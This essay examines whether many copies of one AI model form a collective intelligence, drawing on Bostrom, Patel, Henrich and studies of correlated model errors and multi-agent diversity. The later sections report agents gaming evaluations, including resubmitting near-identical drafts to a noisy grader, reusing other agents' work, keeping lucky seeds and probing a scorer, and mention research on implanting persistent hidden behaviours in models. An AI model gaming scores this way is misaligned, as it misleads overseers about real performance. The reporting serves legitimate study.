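In the short essay *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) pointed out that each new copy of an artificial mind could start with all the knowledge its predecessors had accumulated. In a later book with the same title, he described collective superintelligence. The EA Forum's *collective superintelligence* defines this as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, far exceeds that of any existing system. The members need not be cleverer than people. According to *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's notes on the book, such a system is especially good at tasks that split into parts, and it improves with more members or better organisation.

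Bostrom's definition doesn't require the members to be copies. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* quotes a passage in which he treats copying as a separate advantage. He writes that programs can be duplicated quickly, and that a "copy clan" (a group of identical or almost identical programs with a common goal) would avoid the inefficiency of human groups, whose members never want quite the same thing.

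Bostrom's case for copies therefore depends on the copies being alike. They need to differ only to divide labour, and different instructions are enough for that. If a job splits into a thousand known parts, a thousand identical instances can each take one. But in research, people often don't know what the parts are until somebody has had the right idea.

In his January 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel imagines companies staffed entirely by future AIs that can do anything a person can. He is only "25% sure" that this picture is roughly right. Google might run a million copies of its best engineers, or copy a whole successful team and assign the copies to a thousand projects. A central AI chief executive would send out specialised copies of itself and later reabsorb what they had learned. Patel quotes Henrich on collective brains and concludes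 that such firms would speed up cultural evolution because they would have huge populations and transfer knowledge perfectly.

Patel's argument depends more on differences between copies than Bostrom's does. He expects improvements to come from lucky mistakes, deliberate experiments and new inventions, and he suggests that a firm might give more computing power to the departments that perform best. This selection achieves nothing if every department does the same thing. But he also expects the whole firm to follow a single mind's vision, and he doesn't explain how its departments would stay different enough to be worth comparing.

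### How many copies count?

In Patel's view, computing power is the only limit on the number of AI workers. A company could therefore buy a larger population, which the Tasmanians could not do. But the N in Henrich's formula is the number of learners who can learn from one another, so a million instances that never see each other's results are each a separate population of one.

Connecting many copies requires a lot of reading. If each of 1,000 instances writes a 500-word note on what it found, the notes total half a million words. A million instances would produce 500 million words, about as much as 5,000 long books. If every instance reads every note, each doubling of the population quadruples the total amount of reading. Most instances will therefore have to read only a selection of the notes, and a random selection may be no better than none, as Colas and colleagues found with their game-playing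 agents.

The speed of instances may matter more than their number. Henrich's formula gives the gain per generation, which for instances would be a round of trying, comparing and copying. A round might take an hour, and at that pace they would complete about 220,000 in a human generation of 25 years. Going from 1,000 learners to a million adds only 6.9β to the gain in each round, whereas halving the length of a round doubles the rate of progress. Instances would lose most of this advantage if each round had to wait for a laboratory to charge and discharge a real battery.

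*Superintelligence 5* uses an internet search to illustrate the difference between working faster and adding workers. Someone who worked ten times as fast would find a fact in a tenth of the time. Ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one person, and how much sooner depends on how much their performances vary. If all ten made the same searches in the same order, they would take as long as one.

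### Exact files and lossy summaries

Exact copying of files removes one of the main reasons human groups need to be large. In Henrich's model, the best net-maker's skill survives only as far as learners manage to reproduce it, but a population with files can keep the best version until someone makes a better one.

With Henrich's values of α = 7 and β = 1, a group of 100 people loses 1.8 units of skill per generation. If the same 100 learners keep the best version on file, they improve on it in about 9 per cent of rounds and lose nothing in the rest, for an average gain of about 0.09 units per round. There is then no critical population size, and a small population slowly improves a skill that a human population of the same size would lose.

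This protection covers only what is in the file. An instance usually has to pass on the rest of its context as a summary. Suppose, for illustration, that a summary preserves 90 per cent of the details that matter. If each instance works only from its predecessor's summary, 59 per cent of the original details remain after five handovers and 35 per cent after ten. Saving the full record avoids this loss, but later instances need time and room in their context to read it.

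Patel hopes that future AIs will avoid the problem by exchanging their internal states directly instead of writing words, with "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". He also mentions editing the weights to add particular insights. He gives no measurements to support these guesses about future technology. In a footnote, he suggests a reason to keep something like words: having to compress what you know into a short message can turn information into insight.

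*Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) makes a related point about people. Raw information is often too complex to learn, but a short rule that captures it is easy to pass on. Scientists' theories compress information in this way. A summary is therefore not always worse than the full record, provided its writer knew what to leave out. Machines can process far more data than people and may need less compression, so biologists might one day pass on measured protein structures to train better models instead of refining theories of how atoms interact.

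### Better copying with less variance

Better copying can reduce both α, the typical loss in Henrich's model, and β, the spread of results. The formula gives very different results depending on how much of the spread survives:

| Copying | α | β | Learners needed to improve | Change per generation, 1,000 learners | Change per generation, 1 million learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The net-makers' example | 7 | 1 | 616 | 0.5 | 7.4 |
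| Half the loss, same spread | 3.5 | 1 | 19 | 4.0 | 10.9 |
| A tenth of the loss, a tenth of the spread | 0.7 | 0.1 | 616 | 0.05 | 0.7 |
| Half the loss, a tenth of the spread | 3.5 | 0.1 | about 900 trillion | −2.8 | −2.1 |

Halving the loss helps a lot if learners still vary as much as before. If loss and spread shrink in the same proportion, the threshold does not change and progress slows to a tenth of its previous rate. In the last row, where the spread shrinks more than the loss, even a million learners become less skilled with every generation.

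The last row is the worrying one for copies, because instances with identical weights might well misread a difficult note in the same way.

Files would prevent the decline but wouldn't bring progress. With α = 3.5 and β = 0.1, the chance that at least one of a million learners beats the stored version is about 1 in 1.6 billion per round. Even at one round an hour, an improvement would take about 180,000 years on average.

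These values of α and β are invented, and nobody has measured them for instances of a model. Developers can also widen the spread on purpose by giving instances different documents, assigning them different methods, or making the sampling of words more random. More random sampling produces more bad results as well as more unusual ones, so α rises along with β, and the improvement depends on whether β rises faster. Different documents and methods look more promising because they can add variety without adding mistakes. Experiments are needed to measure how far they overcome the similarity that comes from identical weights.

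### What Henrich told Patel

In March 2025 Patel put his case to Henrich in the interview *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*. He suggested that AIs might gain as large an advantage in social learning as humans gained over other primates, because they could copy everything they know, communicate without words and increase their numbers at will. Henrich said he had no strong opinions on this, but he saw "great potential for expanding the collective brain". He also agreed with Patel's inference from his work that a single superintelligence would matter less than a society of AIs.

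Henrich's reservations were about where new ideas would come from. Besides copying errors, he stressed chance meetings, and he pointed to research using mobile-phone data that found Silicon Valley companies cite one another's patents more often when their employees go to the same coffee shops. Wars, pandemics and bad weather also keep forcing human societies to change. He said he would worry about a system that was "too homogeneous" and had too few such shocks.

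Patel replied that AIs could in effect meet everybody at once, and that hallucination, a model's habit of stating things that aren't true, may be no different from creativity. Henrich allowed that there might be a way to harness hallucination. Patel then proposed copying the whole culture of a company like SpaceX a thousand times, and trying out other teams with other cultures. Henrich found this interesting but worried about copying too faithfully, since a culture that works now may fail a decade later when conditions have changed. He suggested keeping "lots of different variants". Copying SpaceX a thousand times would spread a culture that already works, but the firm would need the other teams to find a better one.

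Some of Henrich's worries apply less to software than to people. Chance meetings matter because people can't meet everyone, but a program can send a result to the instance that needs it, if it can tell which one that is. Copying errors matter when there are few other sources of novelty, but an instance can change a design deliberately and keep the original. His worry about homogeneity is harder to answer, because more meetings or experiments won't help much if every instance would think of the same experiment.

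In the interview, Patel asked why the internet had not raised the rate of innovation more, as one would expect from the idea of a collective brain. Henrich didn't have a full answer. He suspects that people need to meet in person to build trust before they share ideas, and noted that direct flights between two cities increase the flow of ideas between them even though both are online. Copies with a common goal might not need to build trust, so this obstacle may not apply to them. Still, the internet shows that connecting far more people does not automatically speed up innovation by a similar amount.

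Henrich later spoke about the loss of variance among human cultures, though not among AIs. He worries that languages are disappearing and Western institutions are spreading around the world. But he also noted that Japanese law, which is much like American law on paper, works very differently because Japanese people tend to prefer mediation to lawsuits. This offers a little hope that identical AI instances might also diverge usefully after working in different places for a long time, although a country that borrows a law already has centuries of its own history, while the instances start out the same.

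### Variety within one model and between several

*Machine culture*, by Brinkmann and colleagues, examines how machines affect the variation, transmission and selection of human culture. Its fifteen co-authors include Maxime Derex, who designed the potion experiment, and Henrich. The article presents a framework with examples and does not measure differences between copies, but it helps to separate several kinds of variety that are easy to confuse.

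A language model has learned from more fields and languages than anyone could study in a lifetime, so it can combine ideas from communities that rarely talk to each other. But every copy has learned the same things. Running more copies produces more attempts at using this knowledge, and adds no new knowledge unless somebody gives them something new to read.

Combining different kinds of mind may also preserve variety. Repeated copying tends to strengthen the copiers' biases, and a population may lose even a very effective solution that conflicts with them. Because humans and machines have different biases, Brinkmann and colleagues expect societies that include both to preserve a wider range of ideas than either would alone. In Go, for example, the quality of professional play hardly improved from 1950 until 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and then rose suddenly.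 Players copied the program, but they also began to make moves unlike both its moves and those of earlier professionals.

Brinkmann and colleagues fear that this variety could shrink. Regulation and market power may leave a few dominant models. Developers may also train new models on text from earlier ones, which can lead to model collapse, where the output narrows to a few types. Human contributions might prevent this, though the researchers think machines could probably find their own ways to stay diverse. Patel's central AI may face a similar risk, because it learns by reabsorbing the experience of its own copies. That experience would be useful to the extent that the copies had met different problems, but training on their similar habits of thought could make the next generation more alike.

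### Thirty instances and a hundred approaches

When instances share a preference, the group tries fewer approaches. Suppose there are 100 possible approaches to a problem, and 30 instances each choose one independently. If every approach is equally likely, the group tries about 26 different ones on average. If each instance instead has a 60 per cent chance of choosing the same favourite, and otherwise picks evenly among the other 99, the group tries only about 12. These figures are illustrative, not measured.

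More instances can make up the difference. Since only 40 per cent of the choices go to approaches other than the favourite, the group needs about two and a half times as many instances, roughly 72 instead of 30, to cover 26 approaches. With a 99 per cent preference for the favourite, it would need about a hundred times as many. No number of instances is enough to cover an approach that none of them would ever choose.

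A shared preference can help, because the favourite may be popular for good reason. If exactly one of the 100 approaches works, the group without a favourite finds it 26 per cent of the time. The group with a favourite does better whenever the favourite has more than about a 16 per cent chance of being the right one. The students in the totem game did well partly because their shared intuitions kept them away from useless combinations. A shared preference does the most harm on old, hard problems, where earlier researchers have already tried the obvious approach and failed.

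### Judging together and searching together

Instances of one model can help each other by pooling their answers, as when a hundred of them estimate whether a drug will work, or by making many attempts and keeping the best. Similarity among the instances affects these two methods very differently.

Suppose the instances' errors of judgement are correlated at 0.5, so that half of the variance in each one's error comes from something they all share, such as a misconception in the weights, and half is specific to that instance. Averaging reduces only the individual half. The average of ten such judgements is about as accurate as the average of 1.8 independent ones, and adding more instances never raises that figure above two. If the correlation is 0.9, the limit is 1.1.

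For a search, suppose instead that the quality of the instances' attempts is correlated at 0.5. The shared part of quality raises or lowers all attempts together, so it doesn't help one stand out. The part that differs between attempts has a spread (standard deviation) about 0.7 times that of the whole, so the expected lead of the best attempt over the average also shrinks to about 0.7 of its value for independent attempts. If quality follows a Normal distribution, the best of 1,000 attempts is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean when they are independent and 2.3 when they are correlated.

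About 55 independent attempts would do as well as the 1,000 correlated ones. Adding copies still improves the best result, although no number of copies can provide a third independent opinion. A million correlated attempts produce a best result 3.4 above the average, slightly better than 1,000 independent ones.

### When nobody can check the answer

The search calculation, like Henrich's model, assumes that somebody can recognise the best attempt. This is easy for some problems, such as writing a program that has to pass a set of tests. For others, such as choosing the most promising of a thousand research proposals, there is no quick test, so the population has to rely on judgement. If the judges are copies too, their shared errors affect the search.

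The table below continues the illustration with 1,000 candidate solutions and poor judges, whose errors are three times as large as the ordinary differences in quality between solutions. It shows how far above average the chosen solution is expected to be, in standard deviations of quality.

| How the population chooses | Independent solutions | Solutions correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A reliable test | 3.2 | 2.3 |
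| 1,000 judges with independent errors | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 judges with errors correlated at 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| One judge | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A thousand independent judges, each of them poor, are practically as good as a reliable test, but a thousand copies are only a little better than one. Similar solutions reduce the gain by about 30 per cent, and similar judges reduce it by more than half. So similarity harms pooled judgement more than checked search, though how much more depends on how hard the solutions are to judge. If the judges' errors were only as large as the differences in quality, a thousand correlated judges choosing among independent solutions would still achieve 2.6.

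AlphaGo Zero, a successor of AlphaGo, is an extreme case of similar players with a perfect test. Brinkmann and colleagues describe how it started without any human knowledge of Go and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It rediscovered human strategies and then found better ones. Its opponent was always a version of itself, but every game ended in a win or a loss, which showed which moves had worked. Few research problems have such a clear test, rules that never change, and trials that need only computing power.

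Patel recognises the need for an outside test. He follows the writer Gwern Branwen, who argues that a company's internal planning must be checked against an independent measure of success, which in a market economy is profit and loss. A firm that grows too large risks losing track of what its customers want. Profit and loss can test a firm's decisions even if all its workers share a blind spot, but the results often come years later. Until then, a firm of copies would have to rely on its own forecasts, and agreement among a thousand copies would be weak evidence that a forecast was right.

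## How alike are the ideas that copies produce, and what keeps them apart?

How weak that evidence would be depends on how alike the copies are. The correlations of 0.5 and 0.9 in the examples were illustrations, but researchers have measured in several ways how similar models' answers and mistakes are, and most of their figures are high.

### Same name, same title, same project

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which groups of agents running on the company's Claude models produced similar ideas. In one, 30 agents started together on building a computer game, and 18 of them created a branch, a separate line of work in the shared code, named "mvp-game-loop". In a writers' workshop with no guidance on subject, several agents in separate runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a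 swarm of agents each to make something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Although these agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

Some of these cases matter more than others. A branch name is only a label, and "mvp" is programmers' shorthand for a minimum viable product, so many people might have picked something close to it. The story title is harder to dismiss, but Anthropic doesn't report how many stories the agents wrote, and it didn't give people the same tasks. The choice of projects matters most for research, because a swarm that puts half its members on two ideas has fewer left for everything else.

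Whole research runs can also turn out alike. In 2026 one team had fleets of four to six Claude agents work on AI safety problems for up to 16 hours, with an automatic test scoring each result. One task was to plant a hidden behaviour in a model so firmly that later training wouldn't remove it. The test turned out to be too easy, so the agents invented harder ones and used them to improve their methods. A repeat of the run went almost the same way. In another task, the agents had to argue that AI safety researchers were absorbing their opinions from Claude. Agents in two runs, which used different Claude models, noticed that a testing tool had a Claude model written into its code. In both runs, without anyone suggesting it, they then calculated what share of the tool's changes Claude had written and made this their main evidence. Two runs are a very small sample, but the agents could have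 looked for evidence in many other places.

### Rivers, weavers and pickpockets

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured similarity on a much larger scale, having more than 70 models each answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times. The requests came from people using a chatbot, who had asked for things like a motto or a product description. A separate program turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and comparing two lists gave a similarity score, with 1 for identical answers. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most described time as a river, and a smaller cluster described it as a weaver.

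The original Artificial Hivemind study used as its baseline the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which was only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same request would score higher than that. They compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, with 20 to 32 per cent of pairs above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect is real, but much of the measured similarity only shows that the answers were about the same subject.

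The evidence for the river metaphor holds up better against this criticism than the evidence for the weaver. In the data from Jiang and colleagues that Schaeffer and colleagues could examine, 90 per cent of the metaphors for time mentioned a river and only 3 per cent involved weaving. In 750 new metaphors from 15 more recent models, 80 per cent mentioned a river, and the rest included pickpockets, glaciers and candles. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

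Neither team knows how often people would choose the river, which is among the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them. It is therefore unclear whether models give a narrower range of answers than people on such tasks or have learned a human habit. This makes little difference to a search, because 85 per cent of the answers that settled on a single metaphor used the river. At that rate, it takes nearly seven attempts on average to get a different one.

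### Models from different companies make the same mistakes

Mistakes are easier to compare than ideas, because the right answer is known. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong, using the answers of 71 models to one set of multiple-choice questions and of 349 models to another. In the first set, the two models chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random. In the second, which had more options per question, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent at random.

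Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend among 130 models, comparing only models from different developers. Rising ability hasn't brought more variety. This may be because better models get only the same few misleading questions wrong, which would make their mistakes look alike without any deeper resemblance.

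In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90 per cent. At least one model answered correctly on 98 per cent of questions, but the vote did not always select that answer.

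*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that the models' errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. It cites 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters. At a correlation of 0.77, any number of forecasters is worth at most 1.3 independent ones, compared with 3.3 at a correlation of 0.3.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The main panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and going from five judges to nine added only 0.2 of a vote. Human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure, depending on the dataset. People share mistakes too, but these models did so much more, even though they came from different companies.

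### Why the answers converge

Copies are more alike than different models are because they have identical weights. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared repeated attempts by one strong model with attempts by six models of roughly equal accuracy. Errors correlated at 0.80 between attempts by the same model and at 0.42 between different models. At those correlations, pooling the judgements of any number of copies gives the equivalent of at most 1.25 independent opinions, compared with about 2.4 for a mixed group.

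Some questions are hard for everybody, which must account for part of the remaining 0.42, though perhaps less than one would think. Kohli controlled for how much people disagreed about each item, and that disagreement explained at most about a third of the panel's shortfall. Overlapping training text probably causes much of the rest.

Further training then narrows what a model will produce. A newly trained base model only continues text, and developers turn it into an assistant by training it on example answers, on preferences between answers, and on tasks with automatic scores. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced this narrowing in Olmo 3, a small model whose developers published every stage. They collected 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. One version learned from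 worked solutions by only two other models and lost 62 per cent of the base model's diversity in that step. Another went on to learn from a wider range of sources and regained some of the loss, but later steps removed it again. The first ended up with 38 per cent of the original diversity and the second with 34 per cent. Versions that skipped the first two rounds and trained only on scored tasks kept 93 per cent. Vocabulary stayed as varied as before or became more so, so the finished models express the same idea in many different words.

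Some of this loss of variety is welcome, because it comes from the model making fewer mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38 per cent of the loss remained on one programming test and 83 per cent on a test of following instructions. An automatic judge also preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time.

Human raters' preferences probably add to the narrowing. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that raters tend to favour answers a base model is already likely to give, even among equally correct ones, so training on their ratings rewards the conventional answer. It also found that fine-tuning left some models more varied than the text they were learning to match, so narrowing isn't inevitable.

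Copies can still behave differently if they have different texts in front of them. In Anthropic's experiments the agents mostly behaved alike, since they had the same instructions and started at the same moment. In the run about safety researchers' opinions, one agent had been resubmitting other agents' work in the hope of a better score. After a restart wiped its context, the same model gathered new data from an online forum instead.

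Contact can erase differences that arise. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents discuss and write research proposals on 20 topics, mostly using a single model, DeepSeek-V3. They calculated how many distinct ideas the proposals amounted to, using a measure that matched experts' judgements 87 per cent of the time. Groups of three scored about 3.1 and groups of seven about 3.3, so the four extra members added almost nothing. Discussion may also fail to bring out what only one member knows. Anthropic gave four agents different facts, including some that pointed to the right choice and were known to only one agent. With most models, the groups chose correctly only 17 to 36 per cent of the time, while a single agent with all the facts almost always did. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, so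 this weakness may be fading.

A shared forum can also make agents' work less alike if they use it to divide up tasks. Anthropic suggests a forum as one possible remedy for conformity, after an experiment in which agents with no other means of coordinating sent 2.4 million requests to a job queue and the system accepted 117. But the agents who built all those ray tracers and compilers could already communicate, so being able to communicate isn't enough.

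Finally, a shared score leads all the agents towards whatever raises it. In the task about researchers' opinions, a language model graded each draft. The agents soon discovered that its grades varied by chance, and all ended up resubmitting nearly identical text until it happened to get a high grade. After about 150 submissions, the argument had barely changed. Even the agent that had gone back to gathering data returned to trying to raise its score when it lost first place. The most inventive run was the one in which the score was already at its maximum, because the agents could not raise it any further.

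### Different instructions

The easiest remedy for similar ideas is to give the copies different prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five ways of rewording a request for a metaphor, such as telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. Under the best rewordings, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48 to about 35 per cent. The number of distinct ideas, by a measure that discounts rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. The share of answers they couldn't classify also roughly doubled, and they didn't check whether the metaphors were any good.

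Most of the unusual time metaphors came from answers that listed several at once. Of the 37 things the models compared time to, 26 never appeared in an answer with only one metaphor. An instance writing a list can see its earlier ideas and avoid repeating them, but it can't see what other instances have written. Asking each instance for twenty ideas may therefore work better than asking twenty instances for one idea each. But five of the fifteen models wrote most of these lists, so the difference could come from those models rather than from the list format.

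Giving agents job titles can make their ideas less varied. Among Chen and colleagues' groups, a team of experts from different fields produced the least varied proposals, equivalent to 4.7 distinct ideas, and a team of early-career researchers with no leader produced the most varied, equivalent to 8.1. The experts' proposals scored slightly higher for quality, 8.5 against 7.9 out of 10, though the judge was DeepSeek-V3 itself. Seniority alone didn't reduce variety, because agents playing senior researchers produced more varied proposals than juniors when they met as equals. Titles seem to have reduced variety when they came with a hierarchy or fixed roles. Titles also add no knowledge. Giving agents different documents would, but none of these experiments tested that separately.

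### More randomness

Developers can also make the choice of each word fragment more random by raising a setting called temperature, but *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why this adds less variety than one would hope. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 for a random city, it repeatedly answered Valparaíso, Chile, though thousands of other cities would do. Models put most of the probability on a few good continuations and spread the rest over a long tail that mixes good and useless fragments. A higher temperature raises the whole tail, so much of the extra probability goes to nonsense. Cutting off the tail removes the nonsense, but also most of the unusual good answers. The researchers found this in 14 models, and larger ones were only a little better.

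The problem grows with the length of the answer. If keeping out nonsense means giving up a fifth of the good continuations at each of 20 steps, only about 1 per cent of the good answers can still appear. This makes randomness a poor way to get an unusual research plan, which takes thousands of steps, though it does little harm where an automatic test can throw out the failures.

Jiang and colleagues tried min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety, and doubled the temperature, but 61 per cent of answer pairs still scored above 0.8 for similarity. They concluded that better training must be part of the solution. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p had no proven effect on diversity, so its failure is little evidence about other methods. That is a fair point about min-p, but their own rewordings mostly made the most common idea less frequent without clearly adding new ones. Karouzos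 and colleagues, who found the narrowing in the model's weights, also doubt that changes made when a model is used can fully undo it.

### Mixing models

Running several different models, rather than copies with identical weights, helps when the models are equally good. Chen compared three answers from different models of similar accuracy with three answers from the single best model, and the mixed group was right 2.7 percentage points more often on average. When models of unequal quality voted, the weaker ones often outvoted the strongest. On hard questions, across 455 combinations of three models, the vote scored an average of 10 points below the best member.

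Mixing model families does even less to reduce the mistakes that nobody notices. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used simple classifiers that read models' internal states to measure how often two models accept the same false claim. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different families (0.26) than in pairs from the same family (0.36). But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9 per cent against 9.8. With another kind of classifier it was higher, at 8.9 per cent against 8.4.

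Making two models more accurate can reduce their shared errors more than making them less alike. If each model accepts 20 per cent of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 4 per cent of them. A correlation of 0.36 between their errors raises that to 9.8 per cent. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it to 8.2 per cent, while keeping the correlation at 0.36 and cutting each model's error rate to 15 per cent reduces it to 6.8 per cent.

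A mixture of models is more useful in a search with a reliable test. On one set of mathematics problems, the best of Chen's 67 models solved 84 per cent, and at least one model solved 95 per cent. All 67 failed on the remaining 5 per cent, a far larger share than their pairwise correlations would predict. On 79 graduate-level science questions with multiple-choice options, at least one model answered each question correctly. Without the options, every model missed ten of them. Research problems don't come with options, so all current models may share a blind spot for some of them.

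### Separate groups and archives

Groups of copies can work apart and exchange results occasionally, like the pairs in Derex and Boyd's potion task. Chen and colleagues tried two versions of this. In one, agents wrote their first ideas without seeing anyone else's, and these groups began with the most varied ideas. In the other, agents split into subgroups. Their ideas became more varied midway through the discussion, and they went on criticising one another for longer. But in a few trials with o1-mini, a model that reasons at length before answering, subgroups made ideas less varied, and GPT-5.1's ideas stayed in the same narrow range under every arrangement tested.

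Separation did not help in the potion task when every pair took the same path. Ten isolated groups of copies with the same weights and instructions may well all make the same choice, so they need different starting points as well as separation.

Two systems from Google DeepMind build separation into the search. In FunSearch, a language model writes programs and an automatic test scores them. The system keeps the programs in separate populations, called islands, and shows the model examples from only one island at a time. At intervals it empties the worst half of the islands and restarts each with a good program from a surviving one. This keeps a dead end on one island from spreading to all the others, but the system spends much of its computing power on islands it later empties. AlphaEvolve, its successor, combines islands with an archive based on a method called MAP-Elites, which sorts solutions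 by chosen traits, such as a program's length and speed, and keeps the best solution of each type. An odd but promising program can therefore survive even if a conventional one scores far higher. Somebody has to choose the traits, though, and an archive sorted by length won't protect an unusual idea of ordinary length. Both systems have found new mathematical results, but we can't tell from those results how much the islands or the archive contributed.

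A simulation suggests why a population may need such barriers. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) added AI to Henrich's model of skill. Some simulated people let AI do most of the work, which halved both the typical loss in copying and the variation in results. Others only asked it for suggestions, which reduced the loss by a fifth and the variation by a twentieth. Populations that handed over the work were ahead at first, but the others overtook them after 18 generations. However, individuals copied whoever was doing better at the moment, so in a freely mixing population everybody ended up handing over the work. Asking only for suggestions, which kept results more varied, could win only where groups kept largely to themselves and the more successful groups spread. The sizes of these effects are based on assumptions, and the model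 describes people who use AI. But a population of copies would face the same conflict between immediate and later success if each instance switched to whichever method was scoring best.

### What variety costs

All these remedies have a drawback, which *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* explains in general terms. Different knowledge gives a society more to combine, but people who know different things find it harder to understand one another and agree on goals. In the paper's model, each person has a fixed capacity to learn, divided among a number of fields. If everyone learns a little of everything, they understand one another but nobody knows much. If each person learns a single field, the society knows far more but its members have nothing in common. Two people can work together only if their skills overlap, and the model measures coordination by how easily one can get from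 any person to any other through these overlaps. Larger simulated populations knew more and coordinated worse. When each person learned more fields, the population knew less and coordinated better.

A growing population can support more specialists if enough links remain between them. A small town needs a general physician, while a doctor in New York can specialize in one part of the kidney because other specialists cover the rest.

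Copies share a language, a background and usually a goal, so they should coordinate easily but produce few new combinations of ideas. Each instance has a limited context, much as a person has a limited capacity to learn. Suppose that an instance can hold twenty papers and a problem involves ten fields. If every instance reads the same two papers from each field, they will all know the same things. If each instead reads twenty papers from a single field, it will have read ten times as many on that field. Ten people who specialised like this might hardly understand one another, but the copies would still have general knowledge of all ten fields in their weights. Copies can therefore probably specialise further than people before coordination breaks down, which makes dividing up the reading a better trade-off for them than for a human team. A mix of different models would have less of this shared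 knowledge.

Henrich advised Patel to keep many variants in case conditions change, but doing so also lowers the population's average below what it could achieve now, as *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* notes. A company running a thousand instances would have to pay for a few hundred of them to pursue approaches that currently score worse, without knowing which, if any, will turn out to matter.

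## What has happened when many instances worked on one problem?

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment showing that variety can help. It ran nine instances of Claude Opus 4.6 on one research problem, giving them different starting points in one run and the same starting point in another. Anthropic and others have also run teams of 3 to 80 instances on searches, software projects and group decisions. Some teams did much better than the same number of instances working separately, and some did worse than a single instance.

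### Nine instances, five days

The research problem was how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. This stands in for people supervising AI that is more capable than they are. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, a small model judged, often wrongly, which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, and a larger model learned from its judgements. A score of 0 meant the larger model did no better than the small one, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct judgements. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23.

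The nine instances then worked on the problem for five days. Each had its own workspace, where it could propose ideas, write code and train models. A server scored their results, and the instances shared findings on a forum and exchanged code. After 800 instance-hours, which cost about $18,000, their best method scored 0.97.

The comparison somewhat overstates how well the instances did. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, the instances had about seven times as many hours, and they could invent methods while the researchers tuned existing ones. The instances could also submit results as often as they liked and use the scores to guide their search. Some trained the same model repeatedly with different random settings and kept the luckiest result. Others worked out a correct answer by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic disqualified the entries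 in which it found cheating.

The winning method also worked on two kinds of task that the instances had not used to develop it. It scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, about double the best human-tuned method's score on code. The instances' second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. When a method from the experiment was tested on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, it improved results by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's summary, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), describes the method used in this test as the instances' most effective. The full report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 may never have been tested this way.

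### What the starting points did

In the run that reached 0.97, each instance started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as examining the model's internal workings or giving some training examples more weight. When all nine instances started the same way, they soon settled on similar ideas. That group's best score was almost triple the researchers' 0.23, or a little under 0.69.

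To measure how varied the ideas were, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort each one into one of eleven families. One family was self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They then calculated the Shannon entropy of the instances' choices at each point in the run:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of instances working on family i. H is 0 bits if all nine work on the same family and about 3.2 bits if each works on a different one. If six choose self-training and the other three each choose something else, H is about 1.4 bits, roughly what two or three equally popular families would give. Entropy fell quickly when the instances started alike and stayed higher when they didn't. The families are broad, so the measure misses differences within them.

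More detailed guidance worked badly. When Claude wrote a long list of specific ideas in advance, self-training dominated the list, and many ideas that sounded sensible failed in practice. A fixed workflow also held the instances back. In small trials of ways to share findings, instances did best with a full copy of everyone's findings in their own workspace. They did worse with a searchable database, because they could search only for things they had already thought of.

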